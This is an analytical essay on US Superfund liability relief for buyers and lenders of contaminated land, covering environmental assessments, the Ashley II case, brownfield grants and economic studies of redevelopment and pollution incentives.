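The 1986 law had required "all appropriate inquiry" but did little to define it. The 2002 law listed ten things that EPA had to include in a detailed rule. Until the rule was ready, buyers could follow a standard from the American Society for Testing and Materials, a private standards body. The standard describes a Phase I assessment, which studies a site's past and present condition without taking samples.

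Evans hires an environmental consultant to do the assessment of the plating works. The consultant starts with title deeds, building records and old aerial photographs, going back to when someone first built on the land. The deeds show three successive plating firms, and a photograph from 1958 shows a dark pond behind the workshop. The consultant then searches government files for waste, underground tanks and spills on or near the site, and checks for any legal claim on the land for past cleanup costs.

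The consultant then interviews past and present owners and occupants. A former foreman remembers workers emptying solvent tanks into the pond. The consultant also walks round the site, finds stained concrete, and looks at the neighbouring land. Evans must consider anything she knows from her own experience, as well as the price. Dunn is asking $500,000 for land that would be worth $2 million if it were clean, and such a large discount suggests contamination.

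These findings have to be recent. Johnson and Parker report that in 2003 an advisory committee recommended a standard to EPA that required all the information to be less than a year old at the time of purchase, and certain parts to be less than 180 days old. EPA's final rule, which took effect in 2006, kept these limits. Someone buying a home to live in needs only an inspection and a title search, provided they give no reason to look further.

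The pond and the stains are "recognized environmental conditions", the industry's term for signs that hazardous substances are likely to be present. The usual next step is a Phase II assessment, in which the consultant drills into the ground and sends soil and water samples to a laboratory. The 2002 law did not say whether a buyer had to do this. Guariglia and colleagues thought a careful buyer should, because nobody can take reasonable steps against a release without knowing where it is. I find this convincing, although a buyer who already has good test results from an earlier owner may not need new ones.

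Suppose the samples show solvents in the groundwater. Before 2002, Evans would have had to give up the purchase or buy without a defence. Now she can buy the land and keep her protection. EPA's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchasers* confirms that buyers may acquire property "knowing, or having reason to know" that it is contaminated. She can also use the results to negotiate the price and plan the work.

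### The windfall lien

If Evans is not liable and the government cleans up her land, she could make a large profit at taxpayers' expense, which is the windfall that worried Northrop in the Maryland case. The 2002 law therefore gives the government a claim on the land, called a windfall lien. Under the U.S. Code, the lien covers the government's unrecovered cleanup costs, up to the increase in the land's market value that the cleanup caused.

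Suppose Evans pays $500,000 for the land, EPA spends $10 million cleaning it up and recovers none of that from anyone else, and the land is then worth $2 million. If the whole increase in value is due to the cleanup, the lien is for $1.5 million, and the fund is still $8.5 million short. If EPA had spent $1 million for the same result, the lien would be for $1 million, and Evans would keep the other $500,000 of the increase. The lien usually lasts until she sells the land or otherwise pays it off.

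It is often hard to tell how much of a rise in land value is due to the cleanup, since land prices also rise for other reasons. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, quotes an EPA policy of generally seeking only the rise that happens after the buyer takes over. This makes sense if the buyer paid a fair price for land that EPA had already partly cleaned, because the seller then received the earlier gain. But a buyer may have trouble borrowing against land with a lien of unknown size, and by 2003 EPA had made two agreements that settled the amount in advance.

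### Innocent landowners and neighbours

The 2002 law kept the innocent landowner defence and added duties after the purchase much like those in Evans's case. Buyers who use the defence must now carry out the same ten-part investigation. The defence can also protect people who inherited contaminated land. It does not protect an owner who discovers a release and then sells without telling the buyer. If Dunn had found the solvents and hidden them from Evans, the law would treat him as liable even though he no longer owned the site.

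Congress also protected owners whose land is polluted by a neighbour's waste, for instance when solvents from the plating works flow under the house next door. Like innocent landowners, these owners must have investigated before buying and had no reason to know of the pollution. They generally don't have to investigate or clean up groundwater polluted by the neighbour's waste. Buyers who did know can still qualify as bona fide prospective purchasers if they meet the conditions for that protection.

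| | Bona fide prospective purchaser | Innocent landowner who bought | Owner of neighbouring land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the contamination came from | Disposal before the purchase | Disposal before the purchase by someone else | A release on someone else's land |
| Could the buyer know about it? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the buyer have investigated? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only purchases after 11 January 2002? | Yes | No | No |
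| Windfall lien? | Yes | No | No |

### How Ashley lost its protection

In November 2003 a developer called Ashley II paid $2.7 million for about 28 acres of an old fertiliser works in Charleston, South Carolina. It knew the soil contained arsenic and lead, and planned to clean the land and build homes and businesses there. In 2005 it sued PCS Nitrogen, the successor to a firm that had once run the works, to recover its cleanup costs. PCS replied that Ashley II was itself liable as the current owner.

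In 2010, a trial judge agreed with PCS that Ashley had failed several of the conditions. Martin (2011), in *Are You Sure Your Client Is a BFPP?*, called the decision a "nasty turn of events" for buyers and noted that few courts had yet interpreted the protection. The Fourth Circuit rejected Ashley's appeal in *PCS Nitrogen Inc. v. Ashley II of Charleston* (2013), the first appeals court ruling on the protection according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles.

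The appeals court based its decision on a few sumps, underground pits that had collected wastewater from a container-cleaning business. Ashley should have emptied and filled them when it demolished the structures above, and its own expert admitted that it did so a year late. Ashley argued for leniency, saying that developers would otherwise avoid brownfields for fear that a minor mistake could make them liable for everything. The court replied that a buyer who knows about contamination should be at least as careful as an innocent landowner who does not. By waiting, Ashley had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a threatened release. A buyer must meet every condition, so Ashley lost the protection without the court having to find that the sumps had made the pollution worse.

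The rule reasonably requires buyers to be careful about known waste, but the penalty bears no relation to the mistake. A buyer who fills some pits a year late can become liable for a century of arsenic contamination caused by others.

In practice, Ashley owed only a small share of the costs. The trial judge assigned 5 percent to Ashley, 30 percent to PCS and 45 percent to the company that had left most of the arsenic and lead. Ashley had spent at least $194,000 by then, so its share of that was about $10,000. It would also owe 5 percent of any later costs. But this result depended on other parties being able to pay. The court noted that judges may divide a bankrupt party's share among the remaining parties, so a buyer in Ashley's position at a site with no solvent polluter could owe most of the costs.

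### Did the law help private buyers?

Some lawyers doubted from the start that the law would help buyers. Johnson and Parker, of the law firm Jones Day, wrote that it was "of virtually no use to private purchasers" of industrial land. Two of their three reasons were mistaken. They said a buyer had to believe the land was clean, confusing the new protection with the innocent landowner defence, which does require this. They also said too few sites met the law's definition of a brownfield. That definition decides which sites can get grants, but the buyer's protection covers any contaminated site, even one on the National Priorities List.

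Their third reason, that buyers had to clean up the site before they were protected, overstates the law, which requires reasonable steps rather than a full cleanup. These may be as simple as putting up a fence or emptying a leaking tank. But in 2002 nobody knew how much more a court might require. Meltz (2002) warned in *"Innocent Landowners" and "Prospective Purchasers" in the Superfund Act* that a buyer who guessed wrong would lose the exemption, as Ashley later did.

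Guariglia and colleagues made better-founded criticisms. They pointed out that a buyer has to prove that no disposal has happened since the purchase, which is difficult for anyone who keeps using a site for industry. Some courts had also counted the leaking of old waste as disposal. If a court did so under the 2002 law, a buyer could fail the condition without doing anything. The appeals court in Ashley's case did not settle this because it had already decided against Ashley on the sumps.

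EPA tried to reduce the uncertainty with guidance on reasonable steps in 2003 and with more comfort letters. It also said that most buyers would no longer need negotiated agreements, though it never stopped offering them. EPA's *Guidance* (2002) now directs readers to a model agreement that EPA and the Justice Department issued in August 2022 for buyers who carry out cleanup work. JD Supra notes that the law's protection applies only to federal Superfund claims, so buyers often combine it with other safeguards, such as promises not to sue.

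It is hard to say how many buyers have relied on the protection, because they don't have to register with anyone and there is no official count. The small number of court cases could mean that the protection works well or that few people depend on it. As written, it is clearly more useful to private buyers than Johnson and Parker claimed. Its main drawback is that a buyer has to keep meeting the conditions, and keep proof of having done so, for as long as someone might sue.

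### Sites in state programmes

The 2002 law also dealt with the worry that EPA might demand more work after a state had approved a cleanup. EPA generally can't order a cleanup or sue to recover its costs at an eligible site if someone is cleaning it up in compliance with a state programme. The rule applies to work done after 15 February 2001, in states that keep a public list of such sites. It doesn't cover sites polluted enough to qualify for the National Priorities List.

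EPA can still step in if:

- the state asks it to;
- the contamination spreads across a state line or onto federal land;
- the site may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment;
- new information shows that the site needs more work.

It normally has to notify the state and give it 48 hours to reply, and must later explain itself to Congress.

This rule applies to whoever is doing the cleanup, so a polluter can benefit from it as well as a buyer. It probably changed EPA's behaviour very little. Guariglia and colleagues cite a Senate report which found that EPA had never taken enforcement action at a brownfield in a state programme unless the state had asked for it. As with the lenders, the law mainly removed a fear of something that had rarely or never happened. It did not stop private parties from suing.

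### The grants

EPA had been giving brownfields grants since 1993, using money from the Superfund budget. The 2002 law gave the programme a separate budget of up to $250 million a year, of which $50 million was for state and tribal cleanup programmes. EPA awards most of the rest through three main types of competitive grant. Assessment grants pay for investigating contamination, and cleanup grants pay for cleaning it up. Loan-fund grants let a city or state lend money for cleanups and use the repayments to make new loans.

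In general, only governments, tribes, non-profits and certain development bodies can apply for the grants, and they cannot use the money for costs they are liable for under Superfund. Evans could not get a grant for the plating works. But the city could have used one to test the site before she bought it, which would have saved her some of the cost of investigating it.

Congress raised the limits in 2018, and raised them again for some of the money in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. The figures below come from EPA's summary and the Congressional Research Service.

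| Largest normal grant | 2002 law | Since 2018 | Half of the 2021 Act's competitive money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | $200,000 | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Cleanup of one site | $200,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Loan fund | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Assessment and cleanup combined | No separate grant | $1 million | $10 million |

EPA can exceed some normal limits for large or badly contaminated sites. It has often set lower limits than the maximum in the last column, such as the $2 million limit for assessments by states and tribes. Applicants for cleanup and loan-fund grants normally must add at least 20 percent from non-federal sources, unless this would cause undue hardship. A normal cleanup grant of $500,000 would pay for only a twentieth of the $10 million cleanup in the plating works example, so these grants are best suited to lightly contaminated land.

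For most of its history the programme received much less than the law allowed. Apart from an extra $100 million in 2009, Congress gave it between $153 million and $173 million a year from 2003 to 2021. The 2021 Act then added $1.5 billion over five years, or $300 million a year. That brought the programme's total for fiscal year 2026 to $470 million, including administration. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) counted about $1.26 billion in grants from fiscal years 2017 to 2023, nearly 93 percent of it awarded competitively.

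That extra money ended with the 2026 fiscal year, on 30 September. For 2027 the administration asked for $92.5 million, about a fifth of the 2026 total, with nothing for state and tribal programmes. The programme's authorisation, the law that sets how much Congress may give it, expired in 2023, but the protections for buyers have no expiry date. Congress has kept funding the programme without an authorisation, as it did for years before 2018.

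In July 2026 Congress had three pending bills to renew the authorisation. One, introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025), would extend it to 2030 and cut applicants' required contribution from 20 to 10 percent. Another, the *Brownfields Revitalization for a Better Tomorrow Act*, would also let business associations such as chambers of commerce apply for grants.

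## Did liability relief bring contaminated land back into use?

By 2002 most lenders and careful buyers had protection from Superfund liability, and cities could apply for grants to test and clean up land. People often conflate three claims about the results: that liability had kept land idle, that removing liability brought the land back into use, and that public money brought it back. Each claim needs its own evidence, because grants could have revived a lot of land even if liability had never been much of an obstacle.

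### Why a polluted site can still sell

Land can come back into use despite liability for old pollution if its price falls enough to compensate the buyer. *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Industrial Real Estate Development*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, makes this point about land known to be polluted. A buyer who expects to spend $500,000 on a cleanup offers $500,000 less, and the sale goes ahead. But if the cleanup would cost more than the land is worth, the owner would have to pay someone to take it, and few owners will. It is also hard to agree on a discount for pollution that nobody has measured.

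The table shows four invented sites, with amounts in millions of dollars. "Later liability" is the average cost of bills that a buyer cannot predict, so a one in ten chance of paying $10 million counts as $1 million.

| Site | Value once clean | Known cleanup cost | Later liability | Worth to an unprotected buyer | Worth to a protected buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly polluted | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
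| Uncertain pollution | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Heavily polluted | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Poor road access | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Protecting the buyer from liability brings only the site with uncertain pollution back into use. The lightly polluted site sells anyway, and protection only raises the seller's price. The heavily polluted site needs at least $1 million of public money as well as protection, and the last site needs a better road. The effect of liability relief therefore depends on how many real sites are like the one with uncertain pollution.

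### Did liability keep land idle?

The best evidence that liability relief brought contaminated land back into use comes from differences between state cleanup laws. Sigman (2010), in *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land*, tracked industrial land prices, vacancy rates and reported brownfields in a group of US cities. Where state law imposed joint and several liability, land prices were lower and vacancy rates in central cities were higher. Prices fell in response to liability, but not by enough to keep all the land in use.

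The main weakness of this study is that states chose their own rules. A state whose factories were closing and leaving waste behind might have passed a tough law for that reason, and it would have had many empty sites even without the law. Superfund also applied in every state, so Sigman could measure only what state rules added to it.

Studies of individual plots give the claim less support. *Urban industrial land redevelopment and contamination risk* (McGrath, 2000) related the prices and redevelopment of industrial plots in Chicago between 1983 and 1993 to the probability that they were contaminated. *The Private Market for Brownfield Properties* (Howland, 2010) quotes a 1995 version of this research, which found that developers were rebuilding on polluted land at discounts "consistent with the limited cost data available". That would make much of Chicago's industrial land like the lightly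 polluted site in the table. But McGrath used probabilities of contamination rather than test results. Superfund liability also applied throughout the period, so the study cannot show how much more land developers would have reused without it.

Schoenbaum (2002) compared brownfields with other plots in one industrial area of Baltimore, using data from 1963 to 1999. She found no systematic link between pollution and a plot's assessed value, vacancy, sales or redevelopment. However, investors may have avoided the whole area because any plot in it could turn out to be polluted, and a comparison of plots within the area would not show that.

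Howland tracked sales from 1990 to 2000 in Carroll Camden, another industrial district of Baltimore. She used government records to find plots with confirmed contamination, and old fire insurance maps to find plots that had once held businesses such as foundries and paint factories. Of the 144 plots that sold, 21 had confirmed contamination and another 23 had a suspicious history. The average discount relative to clean plots was 67 percent for the confirmed plots and 65 percent for the suspicious ones. These figures are very rough. The usual margin of error around the 67 percent ranges from no discount to more than the full price of a clean plot.

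Contamination did not seem to slow sales, though Howland knew the time on the market for only 34 of the 144 plots. Among the plots that sold within a year, 56 percent had confirmed or suspected contamination, compared with 60 percent of those that took more than two years. The slower plots sold for about $826,000 per acre, against $312,000 for the faster ones. Howland concluded that some owners were asking too much, and one owner said, "I have plenty of money and am in no hurry to sell." But buyers eventually paid these high prices, so some owners may have been right to wait.

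The owners and estate agents she interviewed mentioned many problems besides pollution. Some plots were small or oddly shaped, and some streets did not suit modern lorries. Water pipes and sewers were out of date, and old buildings were expensive to demolish. Houses among the factories also put buyers off, partly because they worried that their vehicles would hit children playing in the street.

Polluted land was easier to sell in Carroll Camden than in many other places. The area was close to a major motorway and had no sites on the National Priorities List, and most of its land stayed in industrial use, which requires less cleanup than housing. The city wanted homes on one site and offered the land for just $15,000, but cleanup costs pushed the expected house prices beyond what people in that part of Baltimore would pay.

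Most buyers also had their own money and did not need a bank loan. Howland thinks this helps explain the discounts, because fewer people could bid. Lenders' fear of liability may therefore have lowered prices in Carroll Camden without leaving plots empty.

A 1997 study of 48 projects in 12 cities by the US housing department (HUD), *The Effects of Environmental Hazards and Regulation on Urban Redevelopment*, identified similar obstacles. According to Howland, it concluded that liability and lending problems were real, but that the immediate cost of cleanup was the main deterrent and contamination alone rarely stopped a deal. Most of its evidence came from interviews about particular projects, which may not be typical.

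City governments gave liability more weight. *The Brownfields Phenomenon* (Wernstedt, Heberle and colleagues, 2004) describes a US Conference of Mayors survey in which cities most often named three obstacles: a lack of cleanup money, worries about liability, and the need for site assessments. More than 40 percent of the cities also put market conditions among their top five obstacles. Mayors had a reason to stress problems that Congress could solve.

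Sigman's results and the Baltimore results can both be right. Liability could reduce demand for industrial land across a whole city while people still bought polluted plots in a well-placed district at a discount. Liability probably kept some land empty, but in many places it was not the main reason for vacancy.

### Sales before and after the 1996 Act

Howland's figures also allow a rough test of whether relief helped, because she counted sales up to 1996, when Congress protected lenders, separately from later sales.

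| Plots sold in Carroll Camden | 1990–1996 | 1997–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or suspected contamination | 9 | 35 |
| Next to a contaminated plot | 7 | 21 |
| No evidence of contamination | 18 | 54 |
| Total | 34 | 110 |

Sales of contaminated or suspect plots almost quadrupled, but sales of clean plots tripled. If contaminated or suspect plots had kept their earlier share of the market, about 29 would have sold in the later period instead of 35. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. Howland also counted only the last sale of each plot, which leaves out some earlier sales. Maryland started its own voluntary cleanup programme in 1997, though only two of the 144 plots went through it.

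This is weak evidence, and it comes from a district where banks played a small part. Good comparisons of bank lending before and after 1996, or of purchases before and after the 2002 law, are hard to find.

### What developers would give up for protection

Most of the evidence in favour of liability relief comes from surveys that asked developers what they would do. Wernstedt and colleagues sent American developers a questionnaire about an imaginary townhouse project that would cost $25 million, including $1 million for testing and cleanup, and bring in $30 million. Some 300 developers each made five choices between two packages of help, with the option of refusing both. The packages combined subsidies of up to $500,000, protection from liability, and a requirement to hold a public hearing. The researchers worked out the value of protection from how much subsidy developers would give up to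 get it.

On average, developers valued protection from any further cleanup costs at $702,000, or about 16 percent of the project's profit. They valued protection from claims by third parties, such as neighbours and workers on the site, at $969,000, and treated a public hearing as a cost of $212,000. A later journal article, *Attracting private investment to contaminated properties* (Wernstedt, Meyer and Alberini, 2006), also reported that developers placed a relatively high value on liability relief.

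The estimated value of both kinds of protection was higher than the largest subsidy in the survey, so the estimates depend on an assumption about how developers would have treated larger sums. The protection described in the survey was also better than what Congress enacted. It was complete once the state had approved the cleanup, whereas a bona fide prospective purchaser has to keep meeting conditions for years. Developers worried most about third-party claims, but the 2002 law does not protect a buyer if a neighbour sues for personal injury.

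A European survey compares liability protection with subsidies more clearly. For *The Role of Liability, Regulation and Economic Incentives in Brownfield Remediation* (2002, final version 2005), Alberini, Longo and colleagues interviewed 293 people at a property trade fair in Cannes. The interviewees chose between hypothetical projects, some of which offered a subsidy or a government certificate promising that the developer would not have to pay for future cleanups. The table shows the researchers' model estimates of how often a developer would choose a contaminated site with help over a similar clean site without it.

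| Help at the contaminated site | All developers | Experienced with contaminated land | Not experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 10% of the project's value | 27% | 33% | 22% |
| Subsidy of 20% | 33% | 44% | 24% |
| Liability certificate | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| Certificate and 20% subsidy | 47% | 59% | 36% |

Overall, the certificate was about as attractive as a 20 percent subsidy. Experienced developers responded more to the subsidy, and inexperienced ones more to the certificate. This makes sense if experienced developers already know how to judge and manage the risk. In the American survey, developers who worked mostly on contaminated land likewise valued third-party protection less, at $649,000 compared with $1,081,000 for the rest. Liability relief may therefore work mainly by bringing new developers into the market.

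However, most of the firms surveyed at Cannes worked in Europe, where the rules on liability for old pollution often differ from Superfund's. Nobody in either survey could lose money by making a bad choice. The surveys are good evidence that developers want protection, but much weaker evidence of how many sites that protection would bring back into use.

### Did the grants bring land back?

The best study of public cleanup money, *The Value of Brownfield Remediation* (Haninger, Ma and Timmins, 2017), combines EPA's records on cleanup grants with the prices of nearby houses sold from 1998 to 2012. It covers 327 brownfields whose owners had applied for a grant, of which 197 had won one and 130 had not.

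Haninger and colleagues found that a cleanup affected house prices only within about 2 kilometres of the site, so they used houses between 2 and 5 kilometres away to estimate how nearby prices would have changed without it. When a cleanup finished, prices near the site rose by 6.7 percent while those further away fell by 0.6 percent, which suggests that the cleanup raised nearby prices by about 7 percent. Estimates that account for differences between the houses range from 5.0 to 11.5 percent. They also compared houses near cleaned-up sites with similar houses near uncleaned ones, including sites that EPA had refused to fund, and found increases of up to 15.2 percent.

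This is much better evidence than a comparison of prices before and after a cleanup, but the winning sites may have been more likely to improve anyway, because EPA scores applications partly on the project's feasibility and the community's needs. The comparison with houses a little further away accounts for changes that affected the whole neighbourhood, but not for a new park or shop next to the site.

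The study also shows the effect of whole projects rather than of the grants alone, because a cleanup grant was often a small part of what a redevelopment cost. Haninger and colleagues note that people think the grants bring some relief from liability, so the result combines the effects of the money and the perceived relief. The study, which EPA helped to fund, measured the benefit to neighbouring homes and did not test whether the sites came back into use.

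The main source is EPA's own count, published in *Accomplishments*. By April 2026 the brownfields programme had assessed 42,999 properties and cleaned up 3,063, and 13,025 were ready for their planned use. More properties were ready than had been cleaned up, probably because many turned out not to need cleanup. Even if the country has only 450,000 brownfields, the low end of the usual range, the ready sites are less than 3 percent of the total. State and tribal programmes have completed more than 232,000 cleanups.

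EPA also says that its grants have "leveraged" 228,917 jobs and $45 billion, meaning jobs and money from other sources at sites that received a grant. It puts the average at $19.47 per grant dollar. The money comes from public as well as private sources, according to EPA's 2026 grant announcement, though people sometimes describe it as private investment.

These totals do not show what would have happened without the programme. Suppose a city wins $500,000 to clean up an old mill, and a developer then spends $9.7 million on offices there for 50 workers. EPA's totals would include all of the money and jobs. But if the developer would have bought and cleaned up the mill anyway, the grant only saved him $500,000. If he would otherwise have built the same offices across town, the grant got the mill cleaned up but created no new jobs. The full $9.7 million and 50 jobs are due to the grant only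 if he would otherwise have built nothing.

The way EPA chooses sites makes this problem worse. According to the Congressional Research Service, the criteria for ranking applications include how far a grant will attract other funds and stimulate economic development. These criteria favour sites that developers already find attractive, though they are a sensible way to spend a small budget. EPA's job figures also leave out most of the spending behind each job. EPA counts ten jobs for every $100,000 of grants, or $10,000 per job, but the $45 billion from other sources adds about $197,000 per job.

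EPA makes a similar comparison for tax revenue. It cites a study which estimated that local governments gained between $29 million and $97 million in a single year from 48 cleaned-up sites, to which EPA had contributed $12.4 million. The comparison leaves out what others spent on those sites.

Even so, some projects probably could not have gone ahead without public money. Wernstedt and colleagues cite a review of more than 400 brownfield projects, in which only 20 percent of those with known funding had relied on private money alone. The review drew on media coverage, which favours large projects. The much more ordinary plots that Howland studied mostly sold without government help. Subsidies probably matter most for heavily polluted sites, like the one in the first table, and for land that a city wants to turn into housing.

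### How much was due to liability relief alone?

Several other things changed at the same time as the liability rules. Alberini and colleagues report that 47 states had voluntary cleanup programmes by late 2000, and many of these offered both money and protection under state law. Cleanup methods improved, developers could increasingly buy insurance against unexpected costs, and EPA's grants grew.

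Rising land prices may have mattered as much as any of these. In Carroll Camden, prices rose by about $86,000 per acre each year, after adjusting for inflation, location, size and contamination. That was roughly 10 percent of the average price of a clean plot on the main road, which was $836,000 per acre. A few years of such growth can make a polluted site worth buying. If the site with uncertain pollution in the first table were worth $2.5 million once clean instead of $2 million, an unprotected buyer could pay $300,000 for it and still break even.

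Liability relief probably helped bring some contaminated land back into use, mainly where the pollution was uncertain and the buyer was new to such sites or needed a bank loan. Sigman's results suggest that this effect was real, and the Baltimore studies suggest that it was modest in places with good demand for land. None of the research supports a numerical estimate of the effect.

A better test would look at sites where the buyer had liability protection but the project received no grant. There should be many of these, but researchers have no register of protected buyers to help find them.

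## Did relief from liability weaken care or move costs to the public?

Liability relief probably brought some land back into use. But it may also have led firms to take less care to prevent new pollution, and left taxpayers to pay for cleanups that a lender or buyer would otherwise have funded. Relief for old waste cannot directly reduce care, because nobody can prevent pollution that has already happened. But banks also lend to firms that are still producing waste, and a bank that no longer fears a cleanup bill has less reason to ask how those firms handle it.

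### Why a firm with few assets takes too little care

A judgment-proof firm can cause more harm than it can pay for. The standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), showed that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets, so it ignores the rest of the harm when it decides how careful to be.

Suppose a chemical firm has $5 million in assets and a 10 percent chance of causing a leak that would do $50 million of harm. Better tanks would cost $1 million and cut the chance to 5 percent. They would reduce the expected harm by 5 percent of $50 million, or $2.5 million, so they are well worth buying. But the firm can lose only $5 million, so the tanks would save it just 5 percent of that, or $250,000, and it doesn't buy them. A firm would need more than $20 million in assets before the tanks saved it more than they cost.

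The firm may also open a plant that is not worth running. If the plant would earn $1 million before any liability, it would earn less than the expected harm, which is $5 million without the tanks and $2.5 million with them. The firm would still open it, because it expects to pay only 10 percent of the $5 million, or $500,000.

Shavell found that firms' care suffers less under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if a leak happens. If reasonable care means buying the tanks, buying them saves the $5 million firm its whole expected bill of $500,000 instead of half of it. That is still too little to make the purchase worthwhile, but firms with more than $10 million would now buy the tanks. However, a careful firm pays nothing for the leaks that still happen, so it has no reason to weigh that harm when deciding whether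 to run the plant at all.

Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. At a fair price, covering the whole $50 million would cost the firm without the tanks $5 million, all it has. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. A government can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take, and less careful if it can't. Either requirement can also keep out small firms whose work is worth having.

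### Would a liable lender make the borrower more careful?

Making the firm's bank liable is another way to put more money at stake. Suppose the bank has to pay whatever the firm cannot, which is $45 million after a leak. The bank's expected cost is $4.5 million without the tanks and $2.25 million with them. It could make the tanks a condition of the loan and charge $1 million less interest in return. That would leave the firm $250,000 and the bank $1.25 million better off than without the tanks. If the plant would earn only $1 million, no interest rate could cover the bank's risk and leave the firm a profit, so the plant would not open.

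This depends on the bank being able to check the tanks. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) showed that lender liability can cause more accidents when the bank can't see the firm's precautions. The bank then has to cover its risk by charging more interest, which it can collect only if there is no leak, because a leak bankrupts the firm. The extra interest leaves the firm with less to lose from a leak.

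The $5 million firm would not have bought the tanks anyway, so the table uses an invented firm with $21 million. The other numbers are the same as before. The extra interest is what the bank needs to break even when it expects the firm to buy the tanks. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Bank not liable | Bank liable for up to $10 million | Bank liable for all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank pays after a leak | 0 | 10 | 29 |
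| Extra interest if there is no leak | 0 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| Firm keeps if there is no leak | 21 | 20.47 | 19.47 |
| Value of the tanks to the firm | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Does it buy them for $1 million? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Money available for the $50 million of harm | 21 | 31 | 50 |

If the bank is fully liable, the firm skips the tanks and the chance of a leak doubles. The bank expects this and charges about $3.2 million extra, which leaves the firm with even less to lose. Limiting the bank's liability keeps the firm careful and still provides an extra $10 million for the victims. Pitchford concluded that partial lender liability was more efficient than either full liability or none, and that requiring owners to put in more of their own money could work equally well.

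Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, reported that three separate groups of economists, including themselves, preferred partial to full liability for lenders. In their own model, published in 1997, full liability leads to the right amount of care if the bank can see the firm's precautions and profits, but partial liability does better if it can't.

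Real banks fall somewhere between these cases. They can order environmental audits, write conditions into loans, and refuse to renew a loan to a careless borrower. Economists who responded to Pitchford pointed out that a bank can also learn from small leaks that don't bankrupt the firm, and can charge more after one. Pitchford (2001) accepted in his reply, also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, that lender liability does less damage when firms have more assets or creditors have more bargaining power. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether exempting lenders made borrowers more or less careful.

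### Pollution after the 1996 Act

*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) provides the most direct evidence. It uses the disagreement between courts before Congress exempted most lenders in 1996. In Alabama, Florida and Georgia, the appeals court's Fleet Factors decision meant that a lender could be liable merely for having the capacity to influence how a borrower handled its waste. Courts in several other places required actual management. The 1996 Act should therefore have made more difference to lenders in those three states than elsewhere.

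Bellon compared how pollution changed in the two groups between 1992 and 1999, using a sample of 3,400 plants, 250 of them in the three states. After the Act, the plants in the three states increased the pollution they released on their own sites by about 13 percent relative to the others. This measure excludes air pollution, which Superfund liability doesn't cover. The plants also became less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution, by 37 percent in Bellon's 2021 estimate. A later version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), estimates that investment in pollution-reducing technology fell by only 14.7 percent.

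Several details suggest that lenders were responsible. The increase was larger at firms with heavy debts, at firms closer to bankruptcy, and for chemicals that cause cancer, where a liable bank would have most reason to worry. Air pollution did not change noticeably. Output did not change noticeably in the 2021 study either, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution.

The results give less support to the argument that liability was depriving industry of credit. The 2026 version reports that lenders facing more liability charged more for loans and may have made them shorter, so bankers were right that the risk made borrowing more expensive. But cheaper loans after the Act had only small effects on production. In the 2021 version, employment rose by about 2 percent, or ten workers at a plant with 500.

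The plants in Bellon's sample averaged about 590 workers and $244 million of output a year. Petrol stations and dry cleaners, which bankers had described as the main victims, are much smaller and usually have fewer other ways to raise money. The Act could have helped them a great deal without this showing up in the figures.

The study also has some weaknesses as a test of the Act:

- Only one court's region got the larger change, so anything else that happened in those three states after 1996 could have affected the result. Bellon checked 12 measures of taxes, state finances and economic conditions and found no sign of this, but standard statistical tests can be too confident when there is only one such region.
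- Lender liability was not constant before the Act. EPA's 1992 rule, and its promise to keep following the rule after the courts annulled it, had already given lenders in the three states some relief.
- The estimate for breaches of hazardous waste rules depends heavily on the method. Bellon reported that breaches became more common, but the result reverses if the calculation doesn't allow for different trends over time in different types of firm.
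- More pollution in these records doesn't necessarily mean more contaminated sites. The data include waste that plants reported putting into their own landfills, which may be legal and well contained.

The pollution result is still the best available evidence of how lenders responded to liability. It suggests that some of them made their borrowers more careful, though the size of this effect is much less certain than its direction.

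### Parent companies after the Bestfoods ruling

A Supreme Court ruling two years later allows a second test. A subsidiary called Ott II had run a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, until its parent company sold the business in 1972. The buyer went bankrupt in 1977, and the government wanted Ott II's former parent to pay for a cleanup costing tens of millions of dollars. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the court held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself. Otherwise the government had to show that the parent had abused the separation between the two companies, for instance to commit fraud.

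Before the ruling, some appeals courts already used a narrow test like this one. Others held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or even if they were merely able to control it. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020, final version 2021) compares plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003. It covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. About half of the plants were in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection, a much more even split than in Bellon's study.

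Pollution released into the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent at the newly protected parents' plants, relative to the others. The increase was about 17 percent where the parent was publicly traded. Plants cut production-related measures to reduce pollution by 15 to 17 percent, while output and employment barely changed. Akey and Appel found no rise in pollution at plants without a parent company, whose owners gained nothing from the ruling, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is an unlikely explanation.

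The subsidiaries' finances also got worse. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from a base of 4.3 percent. Pollution rose mostly at the financially weaker subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay what it owes. Akey and Appel didn't find a clear increase in the number of subsidiaries that went out of business.

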